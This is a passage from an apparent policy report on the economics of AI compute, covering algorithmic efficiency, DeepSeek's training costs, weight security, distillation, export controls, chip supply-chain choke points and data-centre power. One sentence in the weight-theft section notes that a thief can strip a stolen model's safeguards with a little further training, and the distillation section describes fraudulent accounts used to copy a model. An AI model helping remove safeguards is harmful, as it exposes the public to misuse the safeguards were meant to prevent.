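If future methods also work better at larger scale, a shortage of chips will slow algorithmic progress too. A laboratory with little compute will get less from a good method and may never recognise it, because the method can look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test. A published or stolen method will also be less useful to an actor that cannot run it at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy, chip supply or permitted compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They estimate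 that the total gain from algorithms over the decade was perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would have delivered.

If the best methods instead gave the same gain at every size, a laboratory with few chips could find them in small experiments and expect them to work as well in a large run. A country with a quarter of its rival's chips could catch up by using methods four times as efficient, if it kept them secret. Restrictions on chips would have little effect on algorithmic research, and a government that wanted to slow AI would have to monitor researchers as well as data centres.

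The ablations contain many examples of the second kind, but the first kind accounts for most of the total. There are only two examples of the first kind, and one is based on calculation rather than experiment, so they are weak evidence about what researchers will find next.

### Does better code make compute matter less?

Critics of the focus on compute argue that if better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed, large stocks of chips should lose their importance. The best-known figures behind this argument come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model put the training cost at $5.6 million. This figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.79 million GPU hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A September 2025 paper in *Nature* put the cost of turning V3 into R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, at $294,000.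 R1 had already alarmed investors in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

The reported chip-hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at six FLOP per weight per token. To finish in the reported hours of pretraining, each chip would have to average about a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The total is about a thirtieth of Ostrovsky's round figure for a frontier run in 2026.

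But the dollar figures cover only final runs, and people compared them with other companies' total spending. The V3 report excludes earlier research and experiments from its figure. Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of the chips, and the R1 figure leaves out the cost of training V3, on which R1 depends. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would cost roughly $80 million at the server prices in Epoch AI's cost model. If final runs took a tenth of DeepSeek's research and development compute, the share one estimate gives for OpenAI in 2024, the full compute bill would be about $56 million, though that ratio may not hold for DeepSeek.

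The prices users pay give the critics broader evidence. For Epoch AI, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In one example from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, scoring 75 per cent on an exam of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. This 750-fold drop was much faster than the average.

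The rate of price decline varies with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on a second. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, so code does not account for the whole decline. But Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, so hardware can explain only a small part.

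All these figures measure what it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. The same improvement also means that a given investment buys better performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the performance effect and distinguishes it from the access effect, in which a given level of performance needs less investment. The paper adapts the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to training data.

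Suppose a small laboratory can use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and a large one can use 10²⁶. The small laboratory can match the large one's current model once efficiency has risen 100-fold. At the historical rate, with the compute required halving every eight months, that takes about four and a half years. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, it takes two. By then the large laboratory's unchanged compute budget is equivalent to 10²⁸ FLOP under the old methods, so it has moved on to new capabilities. In practice, large laboratories have also increased their compute budgets, which widens the gap.

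There is good evidence of the access effect. According to Pilz's team, training a system to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The performance effect is harder to observe directly, but companies spend as though they believe in it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money went towards serving a growing number of customers, so the spending alone does not measure the value of a better model.

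The critics are right about tasks with a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a larger model that does it slightly better. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, cheaper training lets everyone else catch up. But in contests such as financial trading or litigation, a small advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome, and Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep their position there. If a capability is dangerous at a fixed level, governments should worry about falling costs, because these let more developers reach that level and chip controls can only delay them. A government that wants the best cyber-defence or the fastest research still has reason to want the most compute.

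### Faster matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. A fundamentally faster algorithm for it would save computation more broadly than any other improvement in code could. In October and November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs about how fast matrix multiplication can be in theory.

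The ordinary method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's October proof lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. That proof did not construct an algorithm, but Pass (2026) did so by the end of that month in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, that no method can go below 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

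None of this yet saves anything at the sizes used in AI. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as n becomes ever larger. It ignores the constant multiplier, which can be so large that a method is faster only for matrices too big to store. One application of Strassen's method replaces eight block multiplications with seven, which saves at most 12.5 per cent but requires more additions and memory traffic. More than fifty years after the method was published, AI software still mostly uses ordinary matrix multiplication.

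According to OpenAI's November paper, any method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, a realistic size for a large language model, that minimum is about 1.5 billion, while the ordinary method uses 4.4 trillion. A practical algorithm could in principle come closer to the minimum, but none is known.

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, is a similar case. The standard fast algorithm takes about n log n operations. In October OpenAI announced a method that reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", but thought larger improvements might follow. One did within seven weeks. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports OpenAI's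 proof that the minimum is about n times the square root of log n. For a million samples, this could reduce the number of operations by a factor of four or five at most, ignoring constant factors, and the paper includes no implementation. Ordinary language models would benefit little because they do not rely on Fourier transforms.

### Keeping methods secret

A practical version of either algorithm would be hard for its inventor to keep exclusive for long, because anyone who understands a method can use it without taking it away from anyone else. Google researchers published the Transformer, the largest gain in Gundlach's reconstruction, in 2017. Google could not withdraw the design after that, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

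Companies have since become more guarded. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI released details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy gives large developers a further advantage, because they can hire many researchers, find improvements first and use them alone for a while. But other laboratories work on the same problems and often find the same answers. Staff who change employers also take what they know with them, including practical knowledge about large training runs that never appears in a paper. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, makes most non-compete clauses unenforceable.

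Secrecy mainly gives a developer a temporary lead. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, says that models with downloadable weights catch up with the frontier in three months on average. Epoch AI's lag of up to a year applies to smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Neither figure isolates the effect of secrecy, because the followers also buy chips, do their own research and learn from the leaders' published work and products.

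### Copying the weights

Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are stored in files, and a company can restrict access to those. Copying the weights also gives someone more than learning the training method would, because they get the trained model without paying for the training run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in under 15 minutes.

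Mahmood says that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier models. The document argues for tighter security and gives no evidence for this claim, but companies would struggle to disprove it because a theft leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed. The thief can also remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, and the developer cannot recall the file.

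Some developers give their weights away. Meta released the Llama 2 weights in July 2023 for research and commercial use, and DeepSeek did the same with V3 and R1. Outsiders can then study and adapt the model, but the developer can no longer charge for its use, set conditions or cut anyone off. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can still do all three. This is the strongest leverage that code offers, and it depends on having enough chips to serve customers.

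Someone who steals a model's weights is also limited by how many chips they have. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 H100s, which means two standard eight-chip servers. A criminal group could run one copy of the model on that, but running thousands of copies, or serving a country's businesses, takes a large data centre.

### Distillation

A rival can copy much of a model's behaviour without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, many questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. Learning from worked solutions takes the student less compute than finding them by trial and error.

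DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights made by Alibaba. One copy, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, solved 47 per cent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Another was distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on examples from a set of about 800,000 that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1, and it solved 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek owned R1, but any customer who can ask a model questions can try to distil it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

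Developers can ban distillation in their terms of service, look for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model. These measures make copying harder, but answers that are useful to paying customers are also useful for training another model.

Distillation does not remove the need for compute. If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The student must already be a capable model, and someone has to train the teacher first. Distillation therefore speeds up the access effect but does much less to help the copier take the lead.

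### The export classification for weights

The United States briefly tried to control model weights by law. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026.

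The classification could have stopped a law-abiding company from putting its weights in a foreign data centre. It offered little protection against theft, because thieves would ignore the licensing rules, or against distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. It also exempted published weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer could have posted it online without one. The exemption was hard to avoid, because a government cannot usefully restrict the export of a file that anyone can already download.

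The November rule that removed the control on model weights also tightened hardware controls by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese-owned companies.

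## Chips: how AI processors are made and where supply can be cut

Governments can restrict hardware more easily than code because AI processors are physical objects, and only a few companies can do some of the steps in making them. A step with so few suppliers is a choke point, where one company or government can cut others off. Production of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, depends on several choke points. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States but owns no chip factory. A Taiwanese company makes the chip's circuits with Dutch machines and joins them to memory that comes mostly from South Korean firms.

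### Design

The B300 has about 208 billion transistors, the switches that do its arithmetic. Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then places the transistors and wires and checks that signals arrive on time. Synopsys, Cadence and a division of Siemens sell roughly three-quarters of this software. A new supplier would need the confidential manufacturing rules for each new process, which chip factories develop with their existing software suppliers.

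Design is the easiest stage of AI chip production for a rich company to enter. Google has run its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) since 2015, with the American chip company Broadcom doing much of the work of turning the designs into something a factory can make. Amazon also has its own chip, Trainium. Taking Nvidia's customers is harder, because programmers have been writing software for its CUDA platform since 2007 and would have to adapt it for other chips. Google largely avoids that problem by writing software for its own chips.

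Nvidia also has the advantage of ordering early. According to the research firm TrendForce, in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved factory capacity, memory and the special glass cloth used in circuit boards. Google was slower to secure critical components and ran short, which slowed its growth.

### Lithography and fabrication

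A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and then add or etch away material to match. The projection step is lithography, and its optics limit how small the features can be:

smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a process constant of about 0.3. The best deep-ultraviolet machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can print features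 of about 12 nanometres.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, which cost around $200 million each. A laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. ASML and its partners, including the German mirror-maker Zeiss, needed about two decades to make this work in volume production. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older lithography, gave up on EUV.

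Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the main user of these machines. Epoch AI credits it with the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres. (These numbers name generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

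AI chips are unusually hard to make because they are so large. Each of the B300's two pieces of silicon, or dies, covers roughly 800 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can expose at once. About 65 fit on a wafer, enough for 32 chips if all of them work. If defects fall at random, the share of perfect dies is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of small one-centimetre dies are perfect, but only 45 per cent of the large ones are. If a less experienced fab has three times as many defects, the figures fall to 74 and 9 per cent. Designers can still use many flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts, but a newcomer pays far more for each working chip. Fabs learn to reduce defects by making many wafers, so the company with the most orders improves fastest.

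On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new generation of chipmaking technology now takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring to full production. Customers have to fit their designs to one company's process, which Wei said makes it hard to change manufacturer. Samsung and Intel are the nearest rivals. TSMC has an interest in describing the barriers as high, but its plan to spend $60 to $64 billion on equipment and buildings this year suggests that they are. Even Terafab, a chipmaking project backed by Elon Musk's companies, was in talks with TSMC by October, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory they shared.

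Adding a fab for an existing process is quicker. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona fab is finished, and production should start there in the third quarter of 2027, 张 reports.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) cuts the time a processor spends waiting for data. It consists of stacks of memory dies, joined by thousands of vertical connections and placed right beside the processor. The B300 has eight stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in total. Stacking is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 per cent chance of success, only 89 per cent of stacks work.

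SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 were 50, 33 and 18 per cent, in rounded figures from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein's rough estimate for the third quarter, based on regional export statistics, was $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. SK hynix had led the market for years, but it lost time because its newest memory, HBM4, had trouble passing customers' tests. A new manufacturer would probably find those tests even harder to pass.

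HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that third-quarter DRAM revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier, while the volume shipped grew by only about 4 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Most of the big new memory fabs will not start production until 2028. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 per cent, and Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of one memory company's 86 per cent.

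### Packaging and server assembly

Packaging joins the processor dies to the memory. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot make enough connections for a modern AI chip. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of the year's output.

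Packaging capacity is easier to expand than leading-edge fab capacity. Packaging equipment takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts TSMC's planned packaging capacity at 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, up from about 130,000 at the end of 2026. Intel sells alternative packaging, which Wei said he welcomed because every chip Intel packages could mean another wafer order for TSMC.

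Finally, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the chips into servers. One common rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and 36 ordinary processors, along with cooling, power supplies and cables. Several firms can do this work in several countries, so assembly offers much less leverage than the earlier stages. The parts can still run out. Broadcom is short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

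### Which stage limits output now

According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main limit on production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it during 2025 as TSMC added packaging lines. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that the memory shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) also identifies memory as the limit, and cites a TrendForce forecast that the gap between packaging supply and demand would shrink from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent over the year.

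TSMC itself gave a different account in July, when Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 3- and 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity.

Wafers used to be less of a problem for AI companies because most went into phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of CoWoS and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. That will become harder as Nvidia moves to 3 nanometres with its next generation, Rubin, and AI takes a larger share of the wafer supply. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026),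 in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

Memory is probably still the tightest stage for the industry as a whole, given its prices and how long the new fabs will take. TSMC can see its own queue better than the memory makers', which may explain part of the disagreement. An individual buyer is limited by whichever component it didn't reserve.

Manufacturers tend to be slow to add the capacity that would close these gaps, because demand for chips rises and falls and an empty fab is ruinous (Kumar, 2026, *The Endless Chip War*). Wei says he believes each customer's forecast is honest but that the forecasts cannot all come true. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

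### Cutting others off and watching them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections. A government with legal authority over a hub can deny an opponent access or collect information from everyone who passes through. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT's records after the September 2001 attacks to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions.

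The chip industry has clear examples of the chokepoint effect. The United States makes no EUV machines, but ASML's include American parts, and American rules can reach foreign products that depend on American technology. Control also continues after a sale, because a fab needs spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Without them, its machines would gradually fail. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) identifies this dependence as a weakness of China's most advanced fabs, which rely heavily on foreign tools.

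Monitoring chip supply is harder to do well. TSMC knows what it makes and who ordered it, and its visits to data centres suggest that a manufacturer can learn much more if it wants to. But in 2024 TSMC had to stop supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die TSMC had made turned up in a Huawei processor. TSMC had not known where the chips it made for Sophgo would go. Governments can track EUV machines far more easily than finished chips, because chips are small and easy to resell, while an EUV machine is the size of a bus and useless without ASML's help.

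Governments used chips as leverage long before AI. In the 1980s the United States used trade and diplomatic pressure to weaken Japan's chip industry, and it denied chip technology to the Soviet Union. Kumar claims that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War because of this denial, which seems too much to attribute to one cause. The two cases suggest that such pressure works best on a country that depends on the other side's market or cannot build its own industry in time. It may work less well on China, which has a huge market of its own and has had years of warning.

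### Headquarters and factories

A government's leverage over a company depends on whether it has the headquarters or the factory. For the main stages of the B300's production, these are often in different places:

| Stage | Main companies | Headquarters | Main places of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Netherlands, with German mirrors and American light-source technology |
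| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Taiwan, with some in Arizona |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps this difference for 47 countries and territories. The Cambridge project divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. A country holds a position in an element if a company headquartered there supplies it or if production takes place on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of them involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while production for four takes place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing.

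A government has legal authority over what companies headquartered in its country sell and to whom. The government of the country where a factory stands has power over its permits, taxes and electricity and, in a crisis, over the building itself. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of power amounts to control. At SK hynix's memory plant in the Chinese city of Wuxi, for example, South Korea has authority over the company, China over the site and the United States over many of the tools inside.

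The Cambridge count is more useful as a map than as a measure of power because it gives each element one point, so ASML's monopoly on EUV counts the same as any other position. It also helps identify what governments overlook. In the 117 policy documents the project reviewed, about a third of all references were to four elements, including public subsidies and technical standards, while a third of the 137 elements never appeared.

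Goujon and colleagues at the Rhodium Group, a research firm, scored countries' strength in semiconductors from 0 to 4. The United States got 0.7, China 0.6, and America's partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, a combined 2.5. The score averages equipment, materials and fabrication. It leaves out design, where the United States is strongest, but it suggests that much of what people call American leverage over chips depends on other governments' cooperation.

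### The concentration in Taiwan

TSMC plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere. It has also promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but has set no fixed schedule. Taiwan will therefore remain the centre of production for years, and American-made wafers may have to cross the Pacific for packaging until the Arizona packaging plants open.

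This gives Taiwan some leverage. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on its export-control list. Relying on Taiwan also exposes every buyer to the same earthquake, blockade or war, and a blockade could cut off the island's fuel, nearly all of which is imported. China could interrupt production by force but would probably struggle to take over the fabs and keep them running, because they need foreign spare parts, materials and software. A blockade would hurt China too, as many of its phones and computers contain chips made by TSMC. But American companies have more to lose if they have far more AI chips on order.

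### China's hold on minerals

China controls choke points of its own, further up the supply chain. It is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks, according to Goujon and colleagues. It produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of the fibre-optic cables that connect AI servers. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. In 2023 China restricted exports of germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls.

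Rare earths probably give China more leverage. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep powerful magnets working at high temperatures, and China does nearly all of the refining of both. The magnets are used in electric motors, robots and the machines that make chips. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade magnets, or products containing them, even between two other countries. The rule would apply if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 per cent of the materials by value, or $100,000 in a machine with $100 million worth of parts. China borrowed the idea from American rules on foreign products. It then delayed the measure for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

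Goujon's team doubts China could enforce such a rule everywhere but thinks it could frighten companies by enforcing it against a few. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years on average, so the team expects this leverage to last at least until the end of the decade. After that, it may fade faster than ASML's leverage. Other countries already know how to refine rare earths and mostly need money, permits and guaranteed buyers, while nobody outside ASML's network has yet shown they can make EUV machines in quantity.

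Each kind of leverage limits the use of the other. Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing advanced equipment in Chinese fabs. China could respond by withholding magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which toolmakers need.

### What China can make for itself

SMIC and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV. They print the finest layers with deep-ultraviolet machines in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of a defect. Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the Chinese companies' capacity at 7 nanometres.

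One set of estimates suggests that China could make enough dies in 2027 for anywhere from about 1.2 million to more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The low figure assumes that Ascend gets a quarter of the 7-nanometre capacity and that yields are poor. The high figure assumes that it gets half the capacity and that half of the dies work. Doubling the allocation explains only a factor of two in the roughly fivefold difference, so the low figure appears to assume a yield of about 20 per cent. Outsiders do not know the real yield or how many wafers Huawei will keep for its phones.

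For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Huawei's 910C has about 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100, so if China's 2027 chips are similar, the estimates for China come to between 1 million and 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At 2.5 H100e each, Nvidia's 6 million chips come to 15 million H100e, or 7.5 million if Nvidia was counting each chip's two dies separately, as it sometimes does. The low estimate for China for the whole year is a little over half of the computing power OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

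A shortage of memory could keep the real figure near the bottom of the range. The 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so 1.2 million chips would need nearly 10 million stacks, and 6 million would need 48 million. Chinese companies used to import the stacks, and Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million to China in December 2024 alone, just before American controls closed the trade. The stockpiles from those imports will run out. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, was aiming to mass-produce HBM3, an older generation than the B300's memory, in 2026, but Goujon's team considers its ability to do so unproven.

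CXMT has done much better in ordinary memory, where it is two or three years behind the leaders. It has over 16 per cent of the world's DRAM production capacity, up from 10 per cent in 2024. Its share of revenue was only 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 because its rivals sell more expensive products. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), which makes flash storage, had 13 per cent of the world flash market in early 2026, a little over three years after the United States restricted sales to it. More than half of its tools are reportedly Chinese. Manufacturers increase the storage capacity of flash memory mainly by adding layers, which depends more on etching and depositing material than on fine lithography, so YMTC could replace foreign equipment more easily than SMIC.

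China's toolmakers are growing quickly. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of the Chinese market. But the sales of the five largest there have fallen by about 3 per cent a year since the second quarter of 2024, while those of the top five Chinese firms have grown by 36 per cent a year. At the end of 2025 Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, overtook Tokyo Electron and America's KLA to become China's third-biggest supplier of tools other than lithography machines. Naura makes nearly every kind of tool a fab needs, but not the lithography machines that SMIC would need most to move beyond 7 nanometres.

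## Power: getting electricity to a data centre and who can withhold it

A large order of AI chips needs far more electricity than an ordinary connection can carry. Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and its partners are building, will draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). The United States generates several hundred times that amount, but delivering that much power to one site can take years, and at most stages somebody can refuse or set conditions.

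### From the power station to the chip

A large power station generates electricity at around 20,000 volts. A transformer beside it raises the voltage to several hundred thousand for the journey, because wires waste less energy that way:

power = voltage × current

heat lost in a wire = current² × resistance

Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and cuts the loss in the wires to a hundredth. Near the data centre, a substation lowers the voltage again. Equipment in the building and the racks then brings it down to about one volt at the chip. A chip drawing 1,000 watts at one volt needs 1,000 amps, about five times what the main breaker of an American house allows.

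| Stage | What the developer waits for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A large gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transmission | A new high-voltage line | 4 to 8 years in advanced economies |
| Grid connection | Studies and a signed agreement | 34 months (median for US power plants that signed in 2023) |
| Substation | Large transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Building and cooling | Construction | About 3 years, by Jensen Huang's estimate |

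The turbine and transformer figures come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2025, the IEA itself gave the range for transmission lines. The waits overlap, so the opening date depends on the slowest item. For example, a developer can order transformers while the grid operator is still studying the connection.

In a connection study, the grid operator simulates the grid at its busiest hour with the new project added and looks for lines or transformers that would overload. It then quotes a price for the upgrades, and the developer pays or withdraws. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of requests made since 2000, often because they had applied at several locations and wanted only one. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, because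 those studies assumed that someone else would pay for an upgrade. One wind farm's bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running. The median power plant's wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

Data centres wait in a separate queue that works in much the same way. As of October 2025, data centres had applied for 143.5 gigawatts from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas. ERCOT's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Nobody expects all of these data centres to be built, but ERCOT cannot easily tell which ones will be.

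### Ample energy and a full line

A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, about 0.2 per cent of what American power stations generate. But this annual total is a poor guide to whether one place can get a gigawatt on the hottest afternoon of the year.

Suppose two lines serve a town, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, and the town uses 700 at its summer peak. Operators run the grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any one line, so either line must be able to carry the whole load alone. A data centre can therefore have only 300 megawatts at the peak, even if the rest of the country has power to spare. On a mild night, when the town uses 300 megawatts, the data centre could have 700. A developer who insists on 700 at all times has to wait for a third line.

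xAI ran into a limit of this kind in Memphis in 2024. Its data centre could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid when it opened, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site while the utility upgraded the connection. Developers could look for emptier parts of the grid, but most stay close to cities. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, counts 21 large AI sites that American developers are building and places all but two of them within 65 kilometres of a city with 100,000 or more residents.

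### Why the draw more than doubles

A chip's rated power is less than half of what the site must be able to supply for it. For a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200s, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads:

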